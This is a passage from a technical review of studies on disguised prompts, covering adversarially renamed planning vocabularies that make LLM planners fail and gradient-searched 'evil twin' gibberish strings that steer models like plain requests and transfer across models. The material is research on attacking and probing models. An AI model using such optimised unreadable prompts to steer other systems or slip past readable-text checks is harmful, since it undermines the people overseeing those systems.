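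However, this formula measures the model's confidence in the tokens of the question, not those of the answer. Low confidence means that the wording was hard to predict, as is normal for a sentence full of nested negations. Text can be hard to predict but easy to understand: a reader can't predict the digits of a phone number, but can still understand a request to dial it. The drop could therefore occur whether the model lost track of the task, recognised it but had difficulty with it, or even went on to solve it.

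It would be more informative to measure the probability of the correct answer at the position where the answer begins. Researchers could also compare rewritten questions that the model got right with those it got wrong, matched for how predictable their wording is. If confidence in the later layers were lower only for the questions it got wrong, the lower confidence would at least be connected with the failure. Showing that the task was lost would still require a measurement of the task itself.

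### Planning with unfamiliar names

Planning problems make it easier to separate the name of a thing from its function, because the prompt states all the rules. In Blocks World, a robot hand has to stack blocks in a given order. The hand can pick up a block if nothing is on top of the block, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) replaces the names in such rules. In one version, "aegyptianzubruch" requires "frostyaxe", "sarawhiteremoved" and "kilovinylord", and results in "ketozh". A conventional planning program would solve the original and renamed problems in the same way, because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

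The researchers used random English words in one condition and, in another, names from a language model they had trained to find vocabularies that make planners fail. Besides Blocks World, they tested two tasks on a small grid: walking to an object, and fetching a key to open a door. The table shows the percentage of valid plans when the model had to write the whole plan at once.

| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Optimised names |
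|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Open a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

Random words did little harm on the easiest task but halved o4-mini's success in Blocks World. Optimised names did more harm than random words in every case. Obadinma and Zhu measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text less probability. For walking to an object, the original description scored 9.2. Among the descriptions with optimised names, those DeepSeek-R1 usually failed on averaged 16.0, and those it could still handle averaged 17.5. Renaming made the text less predictable, but that did not explain why the model failed on some renamed versions and not others. This is another reason not to assume that a model has lost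 track of the task when it finds the wording improbable.

To test whether the models understood the renamed problems, Obadinma and Zhu asked them to guess an ordinary name for each symbol from the task description, then plan using those names. On the walking task, o4-mini recovered the function of 82 per cent of the symbols, and its success rate rose from 60 to 98 per cent. In Blocks World, o4-mini recovered 49 per cent and its success rate rose from 40 to 64 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 recovered 53 per cent and its success rate rose from 33 to 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models understand the renamed problems but fail to plan in them.

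The walking task supports this conclusion better than Blocks World, where the models misjudged about half the symbols. The scoring was also lenient. Another language model judged the translations and was told to accept any common object as a match for "key" and any property, such as "striped", as a match for a colour. This is reasonable if only the function matters, but 82 per cent is therefore not the share of words recovered.

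The argument also assumes that a model that can translate the names when asked to will do so when asked for a plan, which may not be true. The translated names are also shorter and more familiar, so they may be easier to keep apart over a long chain of reasoning. That would explain why planning in Blocks World improved although many of the translations were wrong. Replacing the names with neutral labels such as A1 and A2 would show how much of the gain comes from the names' meaning.

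### Hidden-state paths in one model

Obadinma and Zhu also recorded the hidden state at each layer of DeepSeek-R1 for three groups of task descriptions: the original, all those with optimised names, and the renamed ones that the model still solved, which they call "failed attacks". They treated the sequence of hidden states across layers as a path, and measured how long each path was and how far the renamed paths were from the original one.

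The distance was fairly stable through most of the middle layers and changed abruptly near the end. The renamed versions had longer paths on average than the original, but the ones the model solved had shorter paths than the renamed group as a whole. The researchers suggest that the model understands the renamed problems in a similar way but becomes unstable when making its final decisions. They add that the analysis is qualitative and may not hold for other models.

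Even for DeepSeek-R1, the interpretation is doubtful. The last layers turn hidden states into predictions of the next word, so descriptions that use different words should diverge there whatever the model understands. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so a longer path doesn't mean more effort, contrary to what the researchers propose. The solved versions differed from the whole renamed group more in the early layers than in the late ones, which would fit a difference in how the model reads the names at least as well as a difference in how it decides. Without patching, the paths can't show which of these differences, if any, affects the plan.

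### Failing to recognise a task and failing to carry it out

The two kinds of failure combine in a model's accuracy:

P(correct) = P(recognised) · P(correct | recognised) + P(not recognised) · P(correct | not recognised)

Accuracy alone does not distinguish failures to recognise a task from failures to carry it out. If a model never answers correctly when it fails to recognise the task, an accuracy of 60 per cent could mean that it always recognises the task and carries it out correctly 60 per cent of the time, or that it recognises the task 60 per cent of the time and always carries it out correctly when it does.

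A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which step failed. GPT-5 had already decoded the digits and found the missing number when it answered 141, so recognising the pattern was not the problem. Similarly, in one of its Blocks World failures, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that its first move broke a rule and called it impossible. It then wondered whether "the objects are not what I think" and submitted the plan anyway. Obadinma and Zhu see this as a failure to understand the vocabulary, but the model had applied the rule correctly, and it could have legally started by taking the top block off the stack. It seems to have understood the vocabulary well enough to see that its plan was invalid, but not well or persistently enough to find a better one.

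In another successful trace, DeepSeek-R1 solved a renamed problem by matching the requirements and effects of actions. It never translates the names in the published excerpts. To recognise a task in this sense, it may be enough to know what each action requires and changes, and a model does not need to know that the task is about blocks. One could test this directly with short questions about a renamed problem, such as whether a certain action is allowed now and what would be true afterwards. A model that gets these wrong has not understood the rules, while one that answers them correctly but produces invalid plans is failing at the search for a plan.

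The results with outside help are less clear evidence. On the walking task with optimised names, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 92 per cent of the time when it planned one action at a time and received its position on the grid after each, compared with 29 per cent when it wrote the whole plan at once. The feedback may have prevented small errors from accumulating, which would suggest that the model's difficulty was in execution. It may also have revealed what the actions did. In a Blocks World test, the model turned the problem into a program and a solver searched for the plan. DeepSeek-R1's success still fell from 72 to 30 per cent with optimised names. Because the solver did the search, some of the failures must have come from the model misinterpreting the rules or writing them incorrectly as code.

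Restating a question's logic often adds reasoning steps. "Great-grandfather's only grandson" takes more steps to resolve than "father", so even a model that understands the question perfectly has more chances to make a mistake. A fair comparison would pair each rewritten question with a plain one that takes the same number of steps. Any remaining drop in accuracy would be due to the wording. If there were no drop, the rewriting would have made the task longer without disguising it.

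Measurements inside the model could distinguish the cases most directly, but only if they target the task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that open models often fail to use new meanings defined in a prompt, even when their hidden states encode those meanings. When this happens, a probe would find the information even though the model fails to use it.

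A small experiment on antonyms could combine both kinds of evidence. The experimenter replaces "opposite" with "lantern" throughout a prompt, gives a few examples, and asks for the lantern of "frugal". The answer "thrifty" would suggest that the model treated the task as finding a synonym, while "rich" would suggest that it treated the task as finding some kind of contrast but produced the wrong word. For the wrong answers, the experimenter then checks whether the lexical task heads output "opposite", and patches in their output from a plain antonym prompt. If the heads did not output "opposite" and patching corrects the answer, the model probably failed to recognize the task, as in the failures that Yang and colleagues traced to weak task heads. If the heads already output "opposite" and patching changes nothing, the fault is more likely in a later step, though the task could also be encoded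 somewhere else.

This would be harder for a planning problem. A plan depends on a state that changes with every action, and in Li and colleagues' experiments a single task vector worked poorly even for simple counting. One would probably have to patch the representations of the rules and the current state separately, at each step where the model chooses an action.

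## Unreadable prompts optimised to produce the same output

In the disguises so far, someone starts with an instruction and misspells it, enciphers it or replaces its words. To make an "evil twin", a program instead starts with a model's responses to a plain prompt and searches for a different string that makes those responses likely. Melamed and colleagues chose the name because the strings work like the original prompt (twins) but look like nonsense to a person (evil). The search considers only the model's output, so the twin need not express the instruction, and the model need not process both prompts in the same way.

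### Searching for a prompt that fits the responses

Melamed and colleagues first sampled 100 responses from Vicuna for each plain prompt. An automatic, gradient-guided search then looked for the string p that made these responses most likely. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the responses, it maximised

Σ ln P(dᵢ | p)

This also minimises the estimated KL divergence from the plain prompt, because the estimate is

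average of ln P(dᵢ | plain prompt) − average of ln P(dᵢ | p)

and the first average is the same for every candidate. Suppose it is −55. A candidate with an average of −59 then has a divergence of 4, and one with an average of −70 has a divergence of 15, but one could rank the two without knowing the −55. The search therefore needs the responses to the plain prompt, but not the prompt itself.

One of the plain prompts was about the problems of AI:

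| Source | Prompt | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | 0 |
| GPT-4's paraphrase | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? | 14.0 |
| Evil twin | True Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI | 4.3 |

As with the request about aerating soil, GPT-4 received only the responses, not the plain prompt. The twin (printed here without one character that does not display) contains "problem", "caused", "use" and "AI", along with the Spanish for "there are", most of the Russian for "which", the Danish for "will" and the Dutch for "would". A reader who knows several languages could guess the topic from these words, but this does not show that the model processes the string that way.

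### Why gibberish can fit better than a paraphrase

The paraphrase and the twin differ by 9.7. If the logarithms are natural, the twin makes the original responses about 16,000 times more likely, on a geometric average, than the paraphrase does. For a response of 100 tokens, this makes each token about 10 per cent more likely on average. A small difference in style could have that effect. "Offer an opinion" calls for a position rather than the list called for by "What are some issues".

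The comparison also favours the search because it could test each candidate on Vicuna, while GPT-4 had to suggest prompts without testing them. GPT-4's suggestions varied widely in divergence. For the question "When were atomic weapons first used?", one suggestion about the bombing of Hiroshima had a divergence of 28.3, but "Describe the first instance when atomic weapons were used" had only 6.3. For a request to explain a quotation, one run of the search ended with an ordinary English sentence, at a divergence of 1.2. Readable prompts can therefore fit very well, and a fairer comparison would use the best of many paraphrases instead of a single guess.

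Unreadable strings also far outnumber readable ones. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token strings. Even if only a tiny fraction of the unreadable strings fit the responses, a search that ignores readability is likely to end on one of them.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, express this argument in terms of probability. The likelihood P(a | q) is the probability of the answer a after the prompt q. To infer which prompt a person probably wrote, one also needs the prior P(q), the probability of the prompt as a piece of text:

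P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q)

Suppose a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and a string of gibberish gives it 0.8. The gibberish then has twice the likelihood. But if the question has a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ and the gibberish 10⁻⁴⁰, the product of prior and likelihood is 5 × 10²⁴ times larger for the question. A search that maximises only the likelihood ignores the priors, so it would still choose the gibberish.

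Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the idea on 371 questions with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. When a gradient search used only the likelihood, many of the strings it found made the answer more likely than the real question did. Their own method, which samples prompts in proportion to the full product of likelihood and prior, gave much more readable questions but made the answers slightly less likely. A gradient search that included the prior still ended on unreadable strings when it began from a random starting point. Leaving out the prior explains why gibberish can score well, but even with the prior included, a search may fail to find the readable prompts that score higher.

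Melamed and colleagues had tried something similar by penalising improbable text. Their twins became somewhat more fluent, but matched the original output less well.

### Failed twins, and twins on other models

With the researchers' main version of the search, the string fitted better than GPT-4's guess for 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 54 per cent for a weaker version. The search found no close twin for some prompts. The best string for "I started eating healthier.", which does not ask for anything, still had a divergence of 17.7. Some of the closest twins are barely disguised. One with a divergence of only 0.9 opens with "Write a customer service response", as the plain prompt does.

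Melamed and colleagues also gave 13 other models the 100 twins that they had optimised on Vicuna. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the plain prompt. Google's Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 twins, GPT-4 on 62 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Vicuna got it on 71, so the twins worked about as well on Gemini Pro as on the model they were optimised on.

These ratings are a less strict test than the KL divergence, because a response in a different style can still answer the request perfectly. A capable model could also answer many of the strings by picking out the readable words, as it would with a badly typed message. One could test this by deleting everything except those words and measuring how far the ratings fall. Haiku's low score is also hard to interpret, because a model that asked what the user meant would have received the lowest rating. All of these models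 date from 2024 or earlier, so the ratings don't show how current models would respond.

The researchers also tested strings optimised on one Pythia model on another of a different size, since models in this family share the same training data. Strings optimised on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Strings optimised on the larger model had an average divergence of 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smaller one. Melamed and colleagues conclude that strings transfer well from large models to small ones but less well from small to large.

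The figures exaggerate this contrast, because divergences tend to be lower on the smallest model whichever strings it receives. It is fairer to compare the transferred strings with those the search found for the destination model. On that comparison, divergence was 4.7 higher for strings moved from the large model to the small one, and 8.7 higher for strings moved from the small model to the large one. The direction of transfer still matters, but the averages also show that most of these strings were poor twins even before transfer.

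### What the tokens contribute

Some twins might work only as a bag of keywords, in which case the order of their tokens should not matter. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each twin and each plain prompt, and compared how much the output changed. On every Pythia model, shuffling changed the output more for the plain prompt in all or nearly all of the 100 pairs. On Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model, this was true for only a quarter of the pairs, and on Vicuna for roughly half. The Pythia result may simply reflect that those twins conveyed little of the request to begin with, so shuffling could not make them much worse.

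The researchers also suspected that a few tokens had most of the effect on the output and the rest had little. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word. This generally changed the output more for twins than for plain prompts, so even the strange-looking tokens seemed to matter.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) report more mixed results from six models with up to 12 billion parameters. They had each model continue Wikipedia passages, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuation. One passage introduced a quotation from a film critic, and Pythia-6.9B continued it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The string found for this passage contains the word "critics" and, like the passage, ends with an opening quotation mark.

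The researchers deleted tokens from the strings for as long as the continuation stayed the same. In Pythia-6.9B they could shorten 73 per cent of the strings, usually by two or three tokens. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code or other non-linguistic material, compared with about a quarter of those that remained. The search always produced strings of ten tokens, so some tokens were probably only filler.

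Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that preserved the continuation. These keywords often had substitutes with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens, which Rakotonirina and colleagues call fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, although deleting a filler changed the continuation. Almost nothing could replace the last token, which usually leads naturally into the continuation, as a quotation mark leads into a quotation.

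Replacing a word in an unreadable prompt sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the continuation changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". So the model seems to take some of the meaning from individual words, even when the string has no recognisable grammar.

The filler-token results contradict Melamed and colleagues' replacement test less directly than they might seem to. Melamed and colleagues measured KL divergence, which reflects every shift in the probabilities, while Rakotonirina and colleagues used an exact-match test, which detects only changes in the most likely text. Melamed and colleagues also replaced tokens with the marker for an unknown word, which is unusual and may itself disturb the model, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues could choose the least disruptive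 of thousands of ordinary tokens.

The shuffling tests are harder to compare. Rakotonirina and colleagues scored the overlap between the old and new continuations from 0 to 1. Shuffling a string reduced the overlap to 0.03, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. For the original passages, the figures were 0.02 and 0.03. Order clearly matters for the strings, so they don't work purely as a collection of keywords. But almost no overlap remained in any of these cases, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether twins or ordinary passages are more sensitive to order.

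Many tokens in ordinary text were dispensable too, as the researchers could delete an average of 61 per cent of those in the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The last token was again the most important. They conclude that the strings exploit the way models process language in general. Their only instruction-tuned model behaved somewhat differently, in that they could shorten just 27 per cent of its strings. The experiment used continuations of Wikipedia text, so it shows how a string can reproduce a sentence but not how it can convey an instruction.

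*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* comes closer to instructions and tests 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. It measures each token's influence by removing that token alone and calculating the resulting KL divergence. In most prompts, a single token had far more influence than the others. In both plain prompts and twins, this token was often a noun or punctuation, which tends to come at the end.

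One plain prompt for Pythia-1.4B was "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." Removing the full stop had the largest effect (4.0), followed by removing "Construct" (2.0) and "book" (1.7). In the unreadable twin, removing the closing punctuation had the largest effect (3.7), followed by removing "URL" (2.7), so the twin still specifies a web address, using a different term. It also contains "books", but in a list of fragments that doesn't read as a request.

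For the two models whose training data they could examine, the researchers found that twins used rarer tokens than plain prompts did. They suggest, but did not test, that these tokens may have an unusually strong effect during the search because the model has had little training on them. This matters for interpretability, because a difference in hidden states could come from the rare tokens rather than the task.

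### Evidence for separate pathways

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) argue in *Unnatural language processing* that models process optimised strings through different internal pathways than they use for natural language. They tested two models from Meta's OPT family, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on factual questions. To find a place's continent, a person might write "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and the model fills in Y. The optimised prompt was "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". They also tested soft prompts, which are sequences of trained vectors that need not correspond to words.

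The search optimised these strings for correct answers, not for matching the output of the human prompt, so they are not evil twins in the strict sense. They also worked better than human prompts. In the larger model, accuracy was 29 per cent with human prompts, 46 per cent with optimised strings and 58 per cent with soft prompts. A model that answers more questions correctly may be using different information, so we should expect some internal difference.

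Kervadec and colleagues compared which MLP units were activated by human prompts, optimised strings and soft prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for two prompts of the same type, and between 13 and 26 for two prompts of different types. Among human prompts in the larger model, overlap had a correlation of 0.60 with agreement in the answers. Between human prompts and optimised strings, the correlation was only 0.13. Two prompts could therefore lead to the same answer while activating quite different units.

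The researchers then looked for words that strongly activated the units typical of each prompt type. In the smaller model, units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why" and "really", while those typical of optimised strings responded mostly to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". Kervadec and colleagues tentatively conclude that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic pathway. But only four units in each model met their criteria for being typical of the strings, which is very little evidence for such a broad conclusion. In the larger model, those four units responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between prompt types tended to be higher. The separation may therefore shrink as models grow, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

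The experiment also did not test whether the pathways cause the answers, because the researchers did not switch the units off or copy their activations between runs. Some influence is plausible, since they chose typical units for which a small change would have a relatively large effect on the output. The results of the later study of fillers and keywords are compatible with separate pathways. A model could use different units for the two kinds of prompt and still depend in both cases on the last token and a few informative words.

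### Probes that recognise twins

If twins and plain prompts activate different units, a probe should be able to tell them apart. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* trained a classifier on the last token's hidden state in each layer, using only the few dimensions where the two groups differed most on average. The classifier recognised twins with high accuracy, even with very few dimensions.

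As baselines, the researchers trained a similar probe to separate plain prompts from other plain prompts, and another to separate plain prompts from random ones. Both did little better than chance. The first result is expected, and it shows that the method does not find differences where there are none. The second is surprising, because meaningless text ought to be easy to distinguish from English. The outcome presumably depends on how they built the random prompts and which dimensions they gave the probe.

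Neither baseline compared twins with random strings, so the results don't show what the probe detects. It may have learned to recognise unusual endings. Many of the twins end in clusters of symbols such as "?)." where the plain prompt has a full stop, and the hidden state at the last token contains a good deal of information about that token. If a probe could separate twins from random strings with the same rare tokens and final punctuation, it would be detecting something specific to twins.

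The researchers next tested whether the twins depended on the dimensions that distinguished them from plain prompts. They set these dimensions to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the model's ten most likely next tokens before and after. This changed the tokens more than zeroing random dimensions did, but in most layers it affected plain prompts about as much as twins. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models.

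This result counts against a simple version of the separate-pathways idea, in which twins rely on dimensions that plain prompts do not need. The dimensions that distinguish the two groups also matter for ordinary text. However, overwriting activations with zeros can cause general disruption, which may explain part of the similar damage. Replacing the twin's values with those from its plain counterpart would be a cleaner test.

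### Why the twins converge in the last layers

When the same researchers compared predictions layer by layer, the gap between twins and plain prompts closed sharply in the last few layers. Two possible explanations are more mundane than the model finally representing the two prompts as the same request.

The first is selection. The researchers kept only twins with a divergence of 10 or less over the whole response. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative:

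KL(whole response) = KL(first token) + expected KL(remaining tokens)

The layer-by-layer measurement ends with the prediction of the first token, so the filter also limits the gap there. The limit of 10 is loose for a single token, but the first token usually accounts for a small part of the total in a long response, so prompts that stayed far apart in the last layer were unlikely to enter the sample.

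The second explanation is that any two prompts with the same next token have to become similar in the last layers, whether or not they ask for the same thing. For example, "The opposite of hot is" and "The winter nights here are very" might both lead to "cold", so the gap between them could also close in the last layers. Comparing twins with unrelated plain prompts that have similar next-token predictions would show how much of the convergence comes from shared output alone.

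The filter also affects how far the results generalise. The researchers attempted 1,200 prompts per model, and between 532 and 1,156 passed the filter. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it kept 532 prompts for the base version and 1,079 for the instruction-tuned one. Part of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models in the early layers may therefore come from comparing different sets of prompts.

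A limit of 10 can also let through strings that fail completely, if the response is short. Suppose a plain prompt gives "cold" a probability of 0.9 and the twin gives it 0.0001. Treating all other answers as one,

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.0001) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9999) ≈ 8.2 − 0.2 = 8.0

This twin would pass the filter even though it almost never leads to the right answer. The same limit is much stricter for longer responses, because it allows only a small difference per token. For simple tasks such as antonyms, it would work better to set a limit per token and also check whether the answers are correct.

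### From similar output to the same task

An evil twin replaces a whole request, including the input, which makes it hard to say whether the model is doing the same task. If the search only has to reproduce "cold", it could find a string about winter that has nothing to do with opposites. Melamed and colleagues used long responses, which make such an accident less likely because the string has to lead the model to many details of an explanation about soil or stars. Even so, the string may convey only the topic and style of the answer, and the model may fill in the rest as it would for any prompt on that topic.

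Readable prompts can produce good answers without stating the task either. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that improved results on seven benchmarks but contained no words related to the task. For mathematics, they rejected any prompt with words such as "calculate" or "number". With Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models, these prompts averaged 73 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for relevant instructions optimised by a program and 60 per cent for the best standard prompt. On the three smaller models, the prompts came close to the best alternative but did not beat it.

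In those experiments the question still contained the instructions, so the system prompt did not have to. An evil twin is used without such a question, so it must convey the request itself. The word filter also did not guarantee that the prompts were unrelated to the aim. When Batorski and colleagues wanted a model always to choose the first option, they used prompts about the theme of being first, which hint fairly clearly at the aim. Still, the results give reason not to infer from a high score that a prompt describes the task.

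A string with an empty slot makes a better test than a string optimised to match one complete request. One could optimise it on many antonym questions, then fill the slot with words not used in the search. If the model answered "shallow" for "deep" and "wasteful" for "thrifty", the string would have to convey something about opposites in general. Kervadec and colleagues' templates have such a slot and were tested on facts not used in the search, so at least some of the strings do convey a relation. But their string for continents contains the word "Antarctica", which could raise accuracy just by making one common answer more likely. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "Antarctica" would show whether it does.

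A string that passed this test might still produce the right answers through a different computation from the plain antonym prompt. The middle layers are the most informative place to check, because hidden states nearer the output may be similar only because both prompts lead to the same answer. A researcher could copy the hidden state at the last token of the optimised string into a translation prompt about a different word, then repeat this with the hidden state from the plain antonym prompt. If both copies made the model give the new word's opposite, at the same layers and with similar reliability, the two prompts would probably share a task representation. Copying from a random string of the same length would show how often the method produces an opposite by accident.

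The studies that measured internal activity used models with at most three billion parameters, and Rakotonirina and colleagues tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. Batorski and colleagues gave their larger model only readable prompts. It is therefore still unknown whether twins and plain prompts become more alike inside larger models, as results from the two OPT models faintly suggest.

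## Unreadable text that models can translate back

An evil twin only has to produce the right responses, so it may no longer contain the request. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead looked for unreadable strings that a model can turn back into the plain sentence. They treated the two texts as equivalent if the model succeeded.

### Searching for a recoverable string

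Let S be the plain sentence, x a candidate string, and t a prompt that asks for a reconstruction, such as a request to translate x into natural language. The search looks for the x that maximises

Σ ln P(S | x, t)

The sum runs over several such prompts and two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Using both models makes it less likely that a string succeeds because of a quirk in one. The search starts with the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them. At each step, it uses gradients to propose many single-token changes and keeps the candidate with the highest sum.

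One of the plain sentences was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." The middle of its unreadable version is

`stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch`

Fragments of code surround this part, and "GoldMine" appears near the end of the string. A reader can find "stock", "price", "last", "week" and "20%", and perhaps "durch", which is German for "by" or "through". But no word clearly means "increased", so the reader would have to guess whether the price rose or fell. A model may be guessing too, because if rising prices are common in such sentences, it can assign "increased" a high probability without getting the word from the string.

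When the researchers asked for translations, 56 per cent of the strings about invented companies and people came back word for word, as did 66 per cent of those for arithmetic problems. They also used a classifier to judge whether the translation and the original agreed in meaning, and it accepted 86 and 65 per cent. (The last figure is odd, since every exact copy should pass.)

The formula gives higher scores for matching the original's exact wording, which makes the criterion stricter than sameness of meaning. "GoldMine's shares rose by a fifth last week" means the same as the original, but a model asked to restate it might keep "shares" and "rose", which would lower the score. The criterion is also looser in one respect, because a model that can restore a sentence when asked may still fail to use it for anything else.

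### Questions about disguised facts

Duan and colleagues therefore tested whether models could answer questions about the disguised text. For one set of questions, GPT-3.5 wrote short facts about made-up companies and people, so that a model could not answer from memory. One fact is that EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packing initiative, and the questions ask what EcoGardens launched and which company launched the initiative. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right keywords. The other set is 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In both sets, the facts are unreadable but the question is in plain English.

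The researchers used the search's starting string as a baseline. It consists of the original words, shuffled, with symbols inserted. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The search used only the first two models.

| Model | Invented: plain | Shuffled | Unreadable | Arithmetic: plain | Shuffled | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
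| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of the last five | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The five models not used in the search kept 82 per cent of their accuracy on invented entities and 62 per cent on arithmetic. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from several of the researchers' own university, instead gives 62 per cent as the arithmetic accuracy itself. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

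The shuffled text contains every word of the original, but the model scored about 27 points lower on it than on the unreadable string, on both sets. The search must therefore have added something beyond the words themselves. It may have put some of them back in a helpful order, since "stock" and "price" are almost next to each other in the GoldMine string. One could test this by deleting everything from the string except the original words and keeping those in the same order.

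The questions about invented entities are also quite easy to answer from fragments. The GoldMine string contains only one company name, so a model can name the company without understanding what happened to it. The plain question, "Which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative?", repeats the rest of the fact. Even without the context, a model might guess that a firm called EcoGardens launched something green. Duan and colleagues do not report accuracy with the question alone, which would show how often such guesses are right.

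The results for individual models depend on the format of the prompt. When the researchers presented the facts in one turn of a conversation and the question in the next, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on plain arithmetic rose from 58 to 77 per cent, while its accuracy on the unreadable version fell from 50 to 40 per cent. On the unreadable version, it therefore retained 52 per cent of its plain-text accuracy in this format, compared with 86 per cent in the other.

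Base models could also use the unreadable strings. Given eight worked examples in plain English, the base version of Mistral-7B solved 71 per cent of the plain arithmetic problems and 38 per cent of the unreadable ones. The base version of Llama-3-8B solved 87 and 42 per cent, respectively. So the ability does not depend on instruction tuning, although these models had plain examples to follow.

### Why arithmetic suffers more

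In one of the arithmetic problems, Carly has 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The unreadable version keeps all these numbers, but it puts "7" before "seastar" and both "5" and "14" just before "starfish". If the question asks for the total number of arms, the answer is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. A model that mixes up the two animals might calculate 7 × 14 + 5 = 103. The model has to work out which number belongs to which animal as well as recover the words. The GoldMine sentence has only one number and one company, so there is little to mix up.

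Duan and colleagues note that the arithmetic problems contain several connected sentences and need several steps of reasoning. They also suspect that their search handles long texts badly, which would mean that part of the loss comes from poor strings. The translation check supports this. If models answered correctly only when the string preserved the meaning and they could also solve the plain problem, their accuracy would be about 0.65 × 0.88 = 0.57 on arithmetic and 0.86 × 0.98 = 0.84 on invented entities. The actual averages were close to this, at 0.54 and 0.80.

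For the two models used in the search, the same calculation predicts 0.65 × 0.74 = 0.48 on arithmetic, but they averaged only 0.31. Perhaps these models can restore a problem when asked to translate it but make less use of that ability when asked to solve it. The comparison is rough because the researchers do not specify which model did the translating.

### Whether models filter out the noise

The researchers propose that a model picks out the meaningful tokens, ignores the rest, and works out how the meaningful ones fit together. To find out which tokens matter, they deleted one token at a time from the arithmetic strings and measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

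importance of a token = ‖h(full string) − h(string without the token)‖

Here h is the last layer's hidden state at the final position. Tokens from the plain version tended to have more influence than the other tokens, most of which had little.

Deleting a token is an intervention, so this is causal evidence that the original words affect the hidden state more, but not evidence of a filter inside the model. The hidden state could change without changing the answer, and words and numbers may influence it more than stray symbols in any text. The researchers could have deleted all the low-scoring tokens at once and measured accuracy. If those tokens are only noise, accuracy should stay the same or rise.

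Another of their experiments gives some behavioural evidence of filtering. They kept only the most influential 70 per cent of the tokens in the plain arithmetic problems, then made a second version with random tokens in the gaps. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 20 per cent without the random tokens and 21 per cent with them. The random tokens did not lower average accuracy, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

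Duan and colleagues instead use this experiment to show that their strings work better than a selection of keywords. Llama-3-70B scored 24 per cent on problems shortened to 70 per cent of their tokens, and 75 per cent on the unreadable strings. But the published example of a shortened problem leaves out the seastar's 14 arms, so no model could calculate the total from it, while the unreadable string includes all the numbers. The comparison shows that a model needs all the information, which is also true of plain text.

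The strings rely heavily on the original words. When the researchers banned those words from the search, the results were much worse. So most of the meaning seems to come from ordinary words that a person could also pick out, and the unfamiliar tokens may do little more than hide them.

The evidence that models rearrange these words is weaker. For three examples, Duan and colleagues compared hidden states for the plain and unreadable contexts as they added the plain question one token at a time. The states became more similar, especially once words relevant to the question appeared. They conclude that the question helps the model to organise the keywords. However, the question comes after the context, so it cannot change the context's hidden states. The similarity must have risen at the later positions, where both runs receive the same question, and identical input would itself make the states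 more alike. A useful control would compare the unreadable context with an unrelated plain context, each followed by the same question.

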